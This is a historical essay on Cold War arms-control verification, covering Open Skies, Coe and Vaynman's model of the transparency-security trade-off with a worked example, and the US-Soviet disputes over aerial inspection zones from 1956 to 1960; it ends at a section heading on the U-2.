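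Unequal gains were a good reason for the Soviet Union to refuse Open Skies only if the information could be used to harm it. Allan Krass thought that Soviet leaders had grounds for suspicion. In his 1985 chapter *The politics of verification*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, he writes that by 1955 the United States had all the weapons it needed to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked an accurate and complete list of targets, which Open Skies would have helped to supply. He also accepts that American officials genuinely feared a surprise attack.

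### The transparency-security trade-off

Access that is good enough to prove a country is keeping an agreement may also reveal secrets a rival can exploit. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models it mathematically.

Coe and Vaynman asked why governments so rarely let inspectors look wherever they like. Arms races are expensive, and both sides would usually do better to agree on the outcome they expect from the race and save the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, a fear that a government could remove by allowing unrestricted inspections.

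Their model has two players. One is a state that might arm, called the monitored state here, and the other is a rival that watches it, called the monitor. They are bargaining over something they both want, such as territory, and each round of bargaining goes as follows:

1. The monitor either makes an offer or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. Costly action ends the game.
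2. The monitored state decides whether to give the monitor access, for example by admitting inspectors or aircraft. It then accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to try to arm in secret. The attempt costs money and may fail.
4. If the attempt succeeds, everyone finds out immediately, and the monitored state can demand better offers from then on. If the attempt fails, the monitor may or may not detect it.

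Spies and other unilateral methods always give the monitor some chance of detecting a failed attempt, and access raises that chance. Access may also help the monitor fight a war or win an arms race, because inspectors notice other things while looking for forbidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman assume that the monitor never raises a false alarm, but say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their main results.

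Without an agreement, the monitored state keeps inspectors out and tries to arm. The monitor tolerates this, arms in response, or goes to war, and in each case someone wastes money. Under an agreement, the monitor makes more generous offers as long as it detects no cheating.

### The two conditions for a deal

An agreement has to make cheating unprofitable, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. In slightly simplified notation, their Proposition 2 gives it as:

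δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × (N − P) − k

The symbols have these meanings:

- δ is the discount factor, or how much a government values the next round compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, and k is what the attempt costs.
- τ is the chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt.
- N is what the monitored state can expect once it has new weapons, and P is what it can expect if the deal collapses.
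- S is the surplus, meaning the total value that the two states save by keeping the deal.

The right-hand side is the monitored state's expected gain from cheating for one round. The left-hand side is its expected loss, assuming the monitor has offered it the whole surplus as a reward for good behaviour. The state loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows it cheated, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it.

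If unilateral monitoring makes τ high enough, the two states can reach a deal without any access. If not, the monitored state can raise τ by opening up, but the agreement must then meet a security requirement as well. Proposition 3 adds it:

1 + δ × C + δ × [λ × N + (1 − λ) × P] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here C is what the monitor could expect from a conflict it started while it had access. The right-hand side is the value of everything the two states have to divide, over all future rounds. The left-hand side adds the value of the current round, what the monitor could get by using its new information to attack in the next round, and what the monitored state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can keep both governments in the agreement.

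### A worked example

The discount factor in this example is 0.9. If each round is worth 1 to the two states together, all the rounds are worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. An attempt to arm lowers a state's payoff by 0.05 and has a 0.1 chance of success, and a newly armed state can expect 6. If the deal collapses, the monitor can expect 5.5 and the monitored state 4. These last two figures are assumed, not derived from the model. They add up to 9.5, so a deal saves 0.5.

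The monitored state can expect to gain 0.9 × 0.1 × (6 − 4) − 0.05, or 0.13, by cheating. If the monitor's chance of detection is only 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.09) × 0.5, or about 0.086, which is less than the gain. The gain and loss are equal when the chance of detection is about 0.21. Because a cheat usually has to keep trying for several rounds, a monitor with that chance of detection in each round would catch a persistent cheat before the weapons were ready about two times in three.

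The security requirement limits C, the monitor's conflict value. The monitored state could get 0.9 × (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4) − 0.05, or 3.73, by expelling the inspectors and arming. Subtracting this and the current round, which is worth 1, from 10 leaves 5.27. C multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9 must not exceed 5.27, so C can be at most about 5.86.

Suppose C is 5.2 when detection is 0.1, the level the monitor can reach without access. How fast C rises from there depends on how much else the inspectors learn. The table compares a slope of 2, where C rises by 0.02 for every extra 0.01 of detection, with a slope of 8.

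| Slope | Monitor's conflict value at the required detection of 0.21 | Highest safe level of detection | Does a deal exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.42 | about 0.43 | Yes, anywhere from 0.21 to 0.43 |
| 8 | 6.08 | about 0.18 | No |

With the steeper slope, access becomes dangerous to the monitored state before it becomes useful to the monitor. Both governments would prefer a deal to an arms race, and inspectors could detect cheating, but no level of access is acceptable to both.

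For simplicity, these figures keep the payoffs after a collapse fixed at 5.5 and 4. In the full model, a monitor that expected more than 5.5 from conflict would punish cheating by attacking while it still had access. That would change both payoffs and therefore the amount of detection required.

A small increase in the value of new weapons can also prevent a deal. If they were worth 7 to the monitored state instead of 6, with everything else the same, the required detection would rise to about 0.43 and the safe limit would fall to about 0.38. No deal would then be possible, even with the gentler slope.

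The first of three corollaries that Coe and Vaynman draw from their propositions is that states can make a deal without access if unilateral monitoring is good enough compared with the temptation to cheat. In the example, a monitor whose spies already gave it a 0.25 chance of detecting cheating would not need inspectors. The temptation depends partly on what the agreement limits, so a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons, for example, needs less monitoring than a total ban.

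Corollary 2 is the more surprising result that a deal always exists if access reveals nothing else of military value, however strong the temptation to cheat. In the example, C would stay at 5.2 however many inspectors arrived, so the monitored state could safely allow any level of detection above 0.21. Even a country that could build a decisive weapon very quickly could make such a deal. If it cheated, its rival would find out immediately and respond as it would have without an agreement, so signing would leave the rival no worse off.

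Corollary 3 covers the cases in between. Where unilateral monitoring is too weak, a deal exists only if the trade-off is mild enough that the access needed for verification is still safe to grant. The trade-off depends on the weapon as well as the country. Inspectors checking a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium would visit a few large, distinctive plants. To check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for work that is quick, small-scale and easy to disguise as testing ordinary explosives.

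### The calculation for each country

Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary states. In the first, a free press reports on the economy, politics and the armed forces, and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit. In the second, the government controls the press, and the army runs the sites and helps keep the government in power. Inspectors in the first state would learn little that outsiders did not already know. Inspectors in the second might learn about other weapons, the state of the economy, corruption, or officers who disliked their leaders.

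In 1955 the United States was much closer to the free-press state. Suppose the United States is the monitored state in the model, and published sources gave Soviet officials a 0.3 chance of detecting a secret attempt to arm. That is above the 0.21 they needed, so they could have relied on an American promise without any flights. They would also have learned little more about American bases from flights, so the slope would have been gentle.

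Soviet secrecy makes both parts of the calculation worse when the Soviet Union is the monitored state. Without access, American analysts might have had only a 0.1 chance of detecting a violation, too low for them to trust a Soviet promise. But aircraft looking for forbidden weapons would also have photographed airfields, factories and air defences that the Americans had never seen, so the Soviet Union had more to lose by opening up.

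American openness could not make up for this. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and monitor each other, and find that no deal is possible if the trade-off is too severe for either state.

But the United States had secrets too. The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments* (1951) examined a hypothetical count of all forces and weapons in both countries, checked by inspectors. Its analysts thought the Americans could gain more in the early phases, because the Soviet Union already knew far more about the United States than the reverse. They warned that the advantage might later pass to the Soviet Union. American superiority lay in research, manufacturing methods and the details of new weapons, none of which Soviet agents could learn from published sources.

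The analysts therefore recommended that inspectors count weapons without examining their performance, and that both countries disclose the least sensitive information first and carry out each step at the same time. Lodge's August 1955 plan had a similar timetable. Judging by the estimate, the 1,000 sites give a reasonable picture of what each side knew about the other's bases, but a misleading one of what each knew about the other's technology, where Soviet inspectors might have gained more.

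The Soviet government described the trade-off itself in a 1959 disarmament proposal to the United Nations, which Coe and Vaynman quote. It wrote of a "contradiction" between the need to give foreign inspectors access and the fear that, until disarmament was complete, their findings might harm national security. This is closer to the model than anything Khrushchev or Bulganin said about Open Skies in 1955, although it doesn't mention that the Soviet Union had more to hide.

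### Battleships and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on negotiations between the two world wars, on Iraq after 1991, and on several Cold War cases, including the failed 1964 freeze proposals, the SALT I agreement and the INF Treaty.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed at Washington and London to limit large warships, but they never managed to limit aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty expected to learn fairly soon if a foreign government started building one. The naval treaties could therefore do without inspectors, as Corollary 1 predicts.

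Aircraft and armies were harder to watch. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country many trained men it could call up quickly. Inspectors could have coped with this. Allied officials had supervised German disarmament after the First World War, and both the British and the French governments thought this had worked. France wanted inspection in any new agreement on air or land forces, but Britain refused.

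British officials feared that the inspectors would expose Britain's military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. The First Lord called the shortage the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers worried that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw how little Britain had to back it up. American officials similarly feared what Japanese inspectors would learn about the defences of the Philippines.

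Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, so the trade-off is not confined to dictatorships. Its fear of exposing weakness resembles the fear Sergei Khrushchev attributed to his father. The case fits the model a little loosely, because the model has only two rivals and some of Britain's anxiety was about an ally. But the contrast between ships and aircraft is good evidence for the theory, because the same governments were negotiating over both in the same period. Coe and Vaynman also considered whether governments had limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons, and found little sign of this in the records.

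### Iraq after the Gulf War

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and its longer-range missiles, and kept economic sanctions in place while inspectors checked. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons but continued to obstruct the inspectors. The United States concluded that Iraq still had something to hide and invaded in 2003.

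Coe and Vaynman argue that unilateral monitoring was too weak for a deal. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards. Thorough inspections could have shown whether it was still hiding weapons work, but they threatened Saddam Hussein personally. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal such work, and the security service that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. The United States was encouraging Iraqis to overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used inspectors' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors mainly at sites tied to Saddam's security, and recordings of his meetings show that he and his advisers discussed the danger inspections posed to him.

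*Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also draws on Saddam's recordings, argues instead that his main problem was that he didn't believe the sanctions would ever end. As early as August 1991, he complained that he had given up his missiles and other weapons and received nothing in return. On this account, his officials admitted only what they thought the inspectors already knew, because any new confession might bring more punishment. In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors. Iraqi officials then put boxes of hidden documents in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there.

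In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the same predicament, in which both confession and denial seemed likely to prolong the sanctions. She adds that Iraq's leaders had trouble controlling their subordinates. Some officials feared that disclosing things would anger Saddam, even after they had permission.

The trade-off explains the later 1990s better than the earlier years. Inspectors asked more often to visit palaces and military facilities after Kamil's defection, and *Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts that fear for the regime's survival mattered by then. Before 1995, Iraqi officials were mostly hiding evidence of weapons that no longer existed, and they handed over much of it once they thought the secret was out.

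Coe and Vaynman go further than this evidence allows when they say the war would have been avoided without the trade-off. In their model, the monitored state obeys because it expects a reward. But in March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam would therefore have had little reason to open his palaces to inspectors even if he had not slept in them.

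### The explanation from domestic politics

Krass and other scholars have looked inside governments for the cause of failed verification. Krass argues that officials who dislike an agreement often find it convenient to say that it can't be verified. The Reagan administration said this in the 1980s about a ban on anti-satellite weapons. Krass cites one analysis that found many of the officials involved opposed any such ban, and others that made a strong case that the ban could be verified. In his 1985 article *Politics of verification*, he points out that nearly all the relevant evidence is secret, so the public cannot easily tell a real difficulty from an excuse.

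Insincerity also makes the negotiating record hard to interpret. Krass notes that both governments often proposed things they expected the other to reject. He cites a survey of past proposals in which 20 of 22 American proposals and 6 of 9 Soviet ones included some form of intrusive monitoring. This difference may not show that the Americans wanted inspection much more, because Krass doubts that the United States would have been so keen on inspectors if the Soviet Union had suddenly agreed. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, remarked that the aircraft company Lockheed might not like having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops.

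Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999) follows the nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She finds that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that made a stable agreement harder to reach. Supporters had to build coalitions slowly, because people disagreed within countries as well as between them. In 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to the online magazine War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

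Coe and Vaynman reply that these quarrels matter only because access is dangerous. Hawks and doves disagree about how likely cheating is and how much harm it would do, so in the model they disagree about how much detection is required. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, both countries could settle the disagreement by accepting as many inspections as their most suspicious politicians wanted.

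This is a good answer when the people involved really want an agreement. In 1984, for example, American officials disagreed among themselves about the trade-off between verifying a chemical weapons treaty and protecting unrelated secrets. The Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded access to all military and government-owned sites, while the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that this would let Soviet inspectors into secret facilities that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

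The reply works less well against people who don't want an agreement. Harmless inspections would deprive them of one excuse, but they could find others. Coe and Vaynman themselves mention that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, because it was confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Historians can learn something about Soviet fears from such a refusal, but they can't infer from it that the United States would have gone through with the deal.

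### Whether secrecy is a trait or a choice

The numbers so far rest on the assumption that Soviet secrecy was a fixed trait of the country. Many Americans saw it that way. An internal CIA note from August 1985 described the Soviet Union as "inherently hostile and neurotic about secrecy and deception" and asked why anyone would want an agreement so sweeping that it needed on-site inspection. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, also complained of Moscow's "obsessive secrecy".

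In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state has good reason to choose secrecy. Without an agreement, it keeps inspectors out even though its rival already assumes that it is arming, because access would help the rival in a conflict. A rival that expects to do better in a conflict has less reason to make generous offers, so secrecy gives the state bargaining power. It also lets the state offer access in exchange for concessions, as when Soviet negotiators put off discussing the flights until the United States settled on a level of forces. American negotiators had much less to offer in return, because they could not trade information that was already public.

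This bargaining power has drawbacks for the closed state. When no deal is possible, it and its rival both lose their shares of the surplus, which totaled 0.5 in the worked example. Secrecy can also frighten the rival into arming more. In 1955, for example, reports of a secret Soviet bomber fleet were an argument for building more American bombers.

Soviet behaviour also varied more than the CIA note implied. In 1947 the Soviet government proposed an international commission with extensive powers to inspect nuclear facilities, but only after all nuclear weapons were gone. In 1959 it agreed to inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. If it had objected to foreign inspectors on principle, it would probably have refused those inspections too.

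The clearest evidence comes from a Politburo meeting in August 1986, a year after the CIA note. The diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would benefit the Soviet Union by letting it see American forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would discover how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army more than they would endanger the country, and some may have welcomed a closer look at the army themselves.

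Soviet secrecy was a choice in the sense that a few leaders could reverse it at a meeting, but doing so took more than thirty years and a new generation of leaders. An American negotiator in 1956 could not have waited that long and would have done better to look for a kind of access that revealed less.

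## Attempts to trade equal zones of inspection, 1956 to 1960

In early 1956, before trying to trade equal zones, American negotiators proposed a smaller exchange. Each country would open a test area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles, about the size of West Virginia, where inspectors could practise aerial photography and ground observation. According to Boulden, the area would contain no sensitive installations. Each government would provide a permanent naval installation, an air force unit and an army combat unit there for the other's inspectors to examine.

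Photographing the test areas would have been easy. Stassen told the Senate in January 1956 that, in good weather, two jets could photograph a strip 490 miles wide and 2,700 miles long in two hours. At that rate, they would have covered the largest test area in under three minutes. Inspectors would have learned more from clearing crews through the border, following air traffic rules and comparing photographs with ground reports than from the photography itself. They would have seen almost nothing useful to an attacker, but they also could not have warned of an attack, because a government planning one would have kept its bombers outside the test area.

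Gromyko complained about the American paper in April. That summer, Lodge hinted at the United Nations that the United States would still begin by inspecting a token portion of each country, but would no longer insist on flights before any disarmament. Gromyko did not respond directly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Lines on a map of Europe

The Soviet Union made the next offer on 17 November 1956, soon after its troops had invaded Hungary and British and French forces had attacked Egypt. Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower about Egypt and enclosed a declaration on disarmament. The Soviet government was now willing to consider aerial photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between NATO's forces and those of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, provided the countries concerned agreed.

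The zone extended 800 kilometres on each side of the border between the two German states, so its eastern edge was close to the Soviet frontier. Western aircraft could have photographed East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia but very little of the Soviet Union, while Soviet aircraft could have photographed West Germany, the Low Countries and Paris but none of the United States. Eisenhower replied on 31 December that he took hope from the offer but regretted that it did not extend to "the centers of our military power".

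On 9 April 1957 the American delegation proposed two zones of its own. One covered Alaska and part of the Soviet Far East. The other covered Europe between 5° and 30° East, from a line east of Paris to a line just west of Leningrad and Odessa, and extended from 45° North to the North Pole. Soviet negotiators complained that the European zone included a large part of the Warsaw Pact and a much smaller part of NATO. On 30 April they proposed moving it five degrees west, to run from Greenwich to 25° East.

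The border between the two German states lay at about 11° East, so the American zone would have extended about 6 degrees west of it and 19 degrees east, and the Soviet version 11 degrees west and 14 degrees east. The Soviet version added south-east England and left only a narrow strip of Soviet territory in the zone. The CIA's *Intelligence Appraisal of the Soviet Aerial Inspection Proposal of 26 April* (1957) judged that inspecting this strip would reveal little or nothing about the Soviet ability to launch a surprise attack.

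A more even split also created a political problem, because the United States wanted to reunite Germany and an inspection system centred on the inner German border would have helped make that border permanent. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that Stassen had told Soviet negotiators the United States would never accept the border as the dividing line. He was pleased that in April, for the first time, they had stopped measuring from it. But the zone they proposed was still much closer to the border than his, and the American government disliked it for that reason.

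The allies whose territory lay inside these lines also had conditions, which Spaak (1957), NATO's secretary general, reported that July in a telegram, *Disarmament*. West Germany firmly opposed mobile ground inspectors in the first phase because it thought they might lead to something like demilitarisation. Italy would accept flights over its own peninsula only if the zone also included Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria, Yugoslavia and northern Albania. NATO's Standing Group, a committee of senior officers, thought the zone had to reach at least 35° East, five degrees deeper into the Soviet Union than the Americans had asked for in April.

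### Seven million square kilometres each

Soviet negotiators proposed exchanging almost equal areas in the Far East. They enlarged the American zone to cover 7,129,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union and 7,063,000 of the United States, a difference of less than 1 per cent. The Soviet part was everything east of 108° East, a line near Lake Baikal. The American part was Alaska and everything west of 90° West, a line that passes close to St Louis and New Orleans.

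In *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee*, Stassen explained to the chief Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, why the United States would not accept this. Seven million square kilometres was 32 per cent of the Soviet Union but 77 per cent of the United States. The American part included the nuclear test sites, a major atomic plant, and many defence factories and large air bases. The Soviet part was less developed and had fewer forces.

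Newspapers had noticed this imbalance within days of the offer. The N.Z. Press Association's *Open Sky Plan* quotes London's News Chronicle, which complained that Soviet planes would get a good look at the whole of America while Western planes got half a look at Russia. The Press (1957), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that American officials suspected the Siberian territory might contain hardly any military installations.

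The CIA's analysts saw more value in inspecting Siberia. Soviet bombers had limited range, so a surprise attack would probably have to pass through airfields in the north-east, the part of the country closest to the United States. Inspectors watching those airfields might deny them to an attacker and leave American air defences with fewer approaches to guard. But the analysts were unsure how long this benefit would last, because the Soviet Union based only a small part of its long-range air force in the region and could move aircraft in or out at short notice. Frequent inspections would therefore have been worth much more than a single survey.

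Stassen wanted the two sides' zones to be about equal in area, make up about the same percentage of each country, and be of comparable significance. The first two conditions conflict if only the United States and the Soviet Union take part. The Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million square kilometres and the United States, with Alaska, about 9.4 million. If each opened 32 per cent, the Soviet Union would open about 7.1 million square kilometres and the United States about 3 million. American allies would have to open the other 4.1 million to make the areas equal. Stassen allowed for this by counting the area opened by each side's whole alliance, which in practice meant relying on Canada.

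He also told the National Security Council on 23 May that the United States, though already much more open than the Soviet Union, should not open its heartland to inspectors until the Soviet Union opened its own. If Soviet agents could already see most of the American heartland, American negotiators would have given up fairly little by offering it. Stassen was treating it as though it were as secret as the Soviet interior.

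### The August package

The American government then stopped trying to match areas for a while. The *Department of State Position Paper* of June 1957 told negotiators to propose opening all of the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union to inspection, and to fall back on the Arctic if the Soviets refused. When bargaining over the Arctic zone, they were not to offer more American territory in exchange for more Soviet territory. West European governments would take the lead on any zone in Europe.

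Dulles presented the resulting offer in London on 2 August on behalf of the United States, Britain, France and Canada. If the Soviet Union accepted either the full exchange or the Arctic zone, the West would also open Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals, subject to the consent of the countries concerned. A smaller European zone was possible, but it had to include a significant part of the Soviet Union. A written version on 29 August tied inspection to limits on troops, a pause in nuclear tests and an end to making nuclear material for weapons, and made all the provisions inseparable.

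The Soviet government had already rejected the zones on 27 August. It accused the Americans of collecting reconnaissance data for a war of aggression and complained that the plan left out foreign bases. It also said flights over the barren Arctic would yield no useful information. Zorin had earlier asked why anyone would want to inspect a region without a living soul in it, according to *West's Plan on Arms*, a newspaper report from that month.

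Boulden notes that the Soviet Union had more people and military installations in the proposed Arctic zone than the United States. Stassen wanted the Arctic coast partly because of the installations on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway. An exchange of Arctic territory would therefore have favoured the United States, but Soviet negotiators could hardly explain why without describing what was there.

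Some American officials also thought the August offer was one-sided. Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, cabled on 3 September that Soviet leaders saw it as so heavily weighted towards the West that Washington should not expect them to accept it. He did not think their refusal was a fair test of whether they wanted an agreement. His view appears in a report by Stassen that James Lay, the National Security Council's executive secretary, circulated in December (Lay (1957), in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*).

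Stassen's report proposed dropping the rule of inseparability and offering new zones. In the north, the Soviet Union would open Siberia east of 108° East and the rest of its Arctic territory, including Murmansk. The West would open Arctic Norway, Greenland, Canada and Alaska, plus enough of western Canada and the north-western United States to match the Soviet area and percentage. This was his earlier formula with the Canadian territory filled in.

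The Joint Chiefs of Staff still thought the zones "weighted heavily in favor of the Soviet Union". Another *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* passed on their comments in January 1958. They objected that many important American bases and factories would be open to inspection in return for a negligible number of Soviet ones, though they did not complain about the zones' areas. They also disliked the European zone because it included most of NATO's installations but only a small part of the western Soviet Union.

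Dulles agreed with them when the National Security Council (1958) met on 6 January. He added that Americans disliked gerrymandering, and that West Coast members of Congress would strongly oppose opening their states to Soviet inspectors while the rest of the country stayed closed. Stassen denied that his zones favoured the Soviet Union, but Eisenhower decided it was not the time for new proposals.

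### The Arctic zone at the Security Council

The Arctic came up again in April 1958, when the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations Security Council that the United States had repeatedly sent nuclear-armed bombers towards Soviet territory after warnings from its Arctic radar stations. It asked the Council to call for an end to the flights, then withdrew its resolution in protest at how the meeting had gone.

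American diplomats answered with their own resolution, which proposed an inspection zone covering the area north of the Arctic Circle, Alaska, and nearby parts of Canada and the Soviet Far East. The UN secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, unusually spoke in favour. On 2 May ten of the Council's eleven members voted for the resolution, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

The proposal was relevant to the Soviet complaint, since inspectors in the Arctic might have helped each side tell a false alarm from an attack. But the zone left out every bomber base in the continental United States and included northern areas from which Soviet bombers might take off. Soviet diplomats called the proposal espionage and said it would do little to prevent surprise attack. John Diefenbaker, the Canadian prime minister, offered to open any part of Canada in exchange for a comparable Soviet concession. Khrushchev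 reminded him of the Soviet offer in Europe and did not directly answer the Arctic offer.

### The Surprise Attack Conference

Khrushchev accepted Eisenhower's suggestion of a technical conference on preventing surprise attack. It opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958 with ten countries taking part. The American and Soviet governments had different ideas about its purpose. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958), which helped prepare the American side, expected discussions between experts, "not negotiations". Vasily Kuznetsov, the chief Soviet delegate, said in his opening speech that reliable protection required a ban on nuclear weapons and the closure of foreign bases. His American counterpart, William Foster, mentioned neither disarmament nor political questions, according to a report in the CIA's files.

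The American experts described a system for watching long-range bombers. Each participating country would be completely surveyed from the air and have observers at its military airfields. The Soviet delegation preferred zones, and again proposed one in central Europe and another covering eastern Siberia and the western half of the United States, adding Iran, Japan and Okinawa. As the West had done in 1957, it linked the zones, so that the United States could not inspect eastern Siberia without also accepting the zone in Europe.

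The Soviet delegation also suggested that each side's aircraft photograph its own territory with representatives of the other side on board, and that a centre staffed by both develop and interpret the film. Neither side would have to worry about bombs or hidden instruments on a foreign plane, and both would work from the same pictures.

This would have removed one American advantage. NATO's Standing Group believed that Western cameras and electronic equipment were better than Soviet ones, and it had opposed joint flight crews in 1957 because they would have made it impossible to use the best equipment safely. What the flights revealed would also have depended on who chose the routes. A host country that planned the flights could have avoided a hidden airfield, but if the visitors planned them, the main loss would have been in picture quality. Either way, the two sides would still have gained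 unequally if they shared the film.

The conference broke up on 18 December and never met again. Boulden thinks it did considerably better on the substance than the UN subcommittee had. But by then both countries were developing long-range missiles. Walter Levison, a photography expert at Boston University, compared finding an underground launch site from the air to spotting a manhole cover from 50,000 feet. He thought inspectors could find the sites if they arrived before construction, but they had less and less time to do so. Inspection zones reappeared in the wider disarmament talks of 1960, but a planned summit collapsed that May after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

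### What would have counted as equal

The table below compares the possible units of exchange, using the earlier example of 1,000 military sites in each country. At the rates assumed there, for every 100 sites opened to them, Soviet analysts find 5 they did not already know about and American analysts find 65. The equal-area rows use the shares of territory in the Soviet offer of April 1957.

| Basis of exchange | American sites opened | Soviet sites opened | New to Moscow | New to Washington |
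|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal area, sites spread evenly | 770 | 320 | 39 | 208 |
| Equal area, Soviet zone nearly empty | 770 | 60 | 39 | 39 |
| Equal number of sites | 320 | 320 | 16 | 208 |
| Equal information | 1,000 | 77 | 50 | 50 |

Area was easy to measure and hard to fake, but trading equal areas favoured the larger and emptier country, especially if it could choose which part to open. Equal percentages would have favoured the United States, which would have had to open less than half as much land as the Soviet Union.

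In the second row, both sides learn the same amount, even though the Soviet Union opens 60 sites in return for 770, a trade the Joint Chiefs would have considered absurd. If eastern Siberia was as empty as American officials suspected, the Soviet offer may have been a reasonable trade in information but a very bad one in bases. The numbers are invented, so they show only that this was possible. They also leave out the value of confirming a suspicion. The Standing Group thought that flights without ground inspection would favour the Soviet Union, because its spies could visit whatever the photographs showed.

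If zones had been matched by their number of sites or military units, as in the 1956 test area, neither side could have offered empty tundra in exchange for inspection of the other's bomber bases. Boulden thinks this might have avoided the dispute over territory. It would still have favoured the United States, which learned more from each site. It also required an honest list of sites or units, and only the Soviet government knew what share of its bases a given zone contained.

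Military value was closest to what officials on both sides cared about, but they had no common way to measure it. The CIA valued Siberia as a route for bombers, while the Joint Chiefs looked for bases and factories there and found few. Soviet leaders worried most about Germany and American bases abroad. Each government could therefore value what it gave more highly than what it received. Stassen told the National Security Council that the American zones covered the areas where about 75 per cent of Soviet forces were stationed, but admitted that those forces could move. A valuation based on forces would have favoured whichever side could more easily move its forces out before the flights began.

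Trading equal amounts of information would have addressed the original imbalance most directly, and it would have favoured the Soviet Union by letting it open far less. In the table, the United States opens everything in return for 77 Soviet sites. But to calculate such a rate, each government would have had to tell the other what its spies already knew, and each would have had a reason to lie. An American president would also have had to persuade senators that the trade was fair because the Soviet Union already knew so much about the United States.

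The United States could instead have accepted unequal zones and compensated Moscow for the difference in some other way, such as by cutting its forces abroad. Stassen wrote in his 1958 *Letter From the President's Special Assistant for Disarmament (Stassen) to President Eisenhower* that reciprocal opening of territory was "advantageous to the free nations". Yet Boulden quotes McGeorge Bundy, later a national security adviser, who found no evidence that anyone concerned with Open Skies had looked for a balancing incentive to offer Moscow. American officials believed that any reliable agreement needed inspection, so they saw no reason to offer anything in return for it.

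## From spy planes to satellites: observation without consent

While American diplomats were negotiating an exchange of inspection zones, the Air Force and the CIA were photographing the Soviet Union without its permission. They used balloons first, then aircraft and, from 1960, satellites. By 1972 the United States could count Soviet missile launchers accurately enough to sign an agreement limiting them, and the Soviet Union had promised in writing not to interfere with the counting.

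### Camera balloons

The Air Force began preparing to photograph the Soviet Union before Eisenhower spoke at Geneva. On 23 March 1955, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Air Force headquarters ordered Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers, to start reconnaissance of Soviet territory. Plastic balloons would carry cameras on the wind from Western Europe across the Soviet Union. The project was called Genetrix, and its cover story was weather research.

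Eisenhower approved the launches in late December, and crews released 516 balloons early in 1956. In its declassified history of the U-2 spy plane, the CIA (1992) reports that the Americans recovered only 46 payloads. Four of the cameras had failed and eight had photographed nothing of value, so about one balloon in fifteen produced anything useful. Many balloons had drifted too far south. The Space Review adds that most of the pictures showed clouds, but that they also revealed a huge nuclear complex at Dodonovo in Siberia. The CIA had so few earlier photographs of the Soviet Union that it still ranked these among the best it had obtained since the Second World War.

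The balloons' cameras hung from steel bars 91 centimetres long, which happened to resonate with a type of Soviet air-defence radar. Radar operators at American and NATO bases around the Soviet Union used this unplanned effect to locate several radars they hadn't known about. Soviet officers had reason to worry that inspection flights would pick up more than evidence of disarmament.

The Soviet government protested and displayed captured balloons in Moscow. Eisenhower decided the balloons caused more irritation than they were worth and stopped the project in February.

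### The U-2 and the missing bombers

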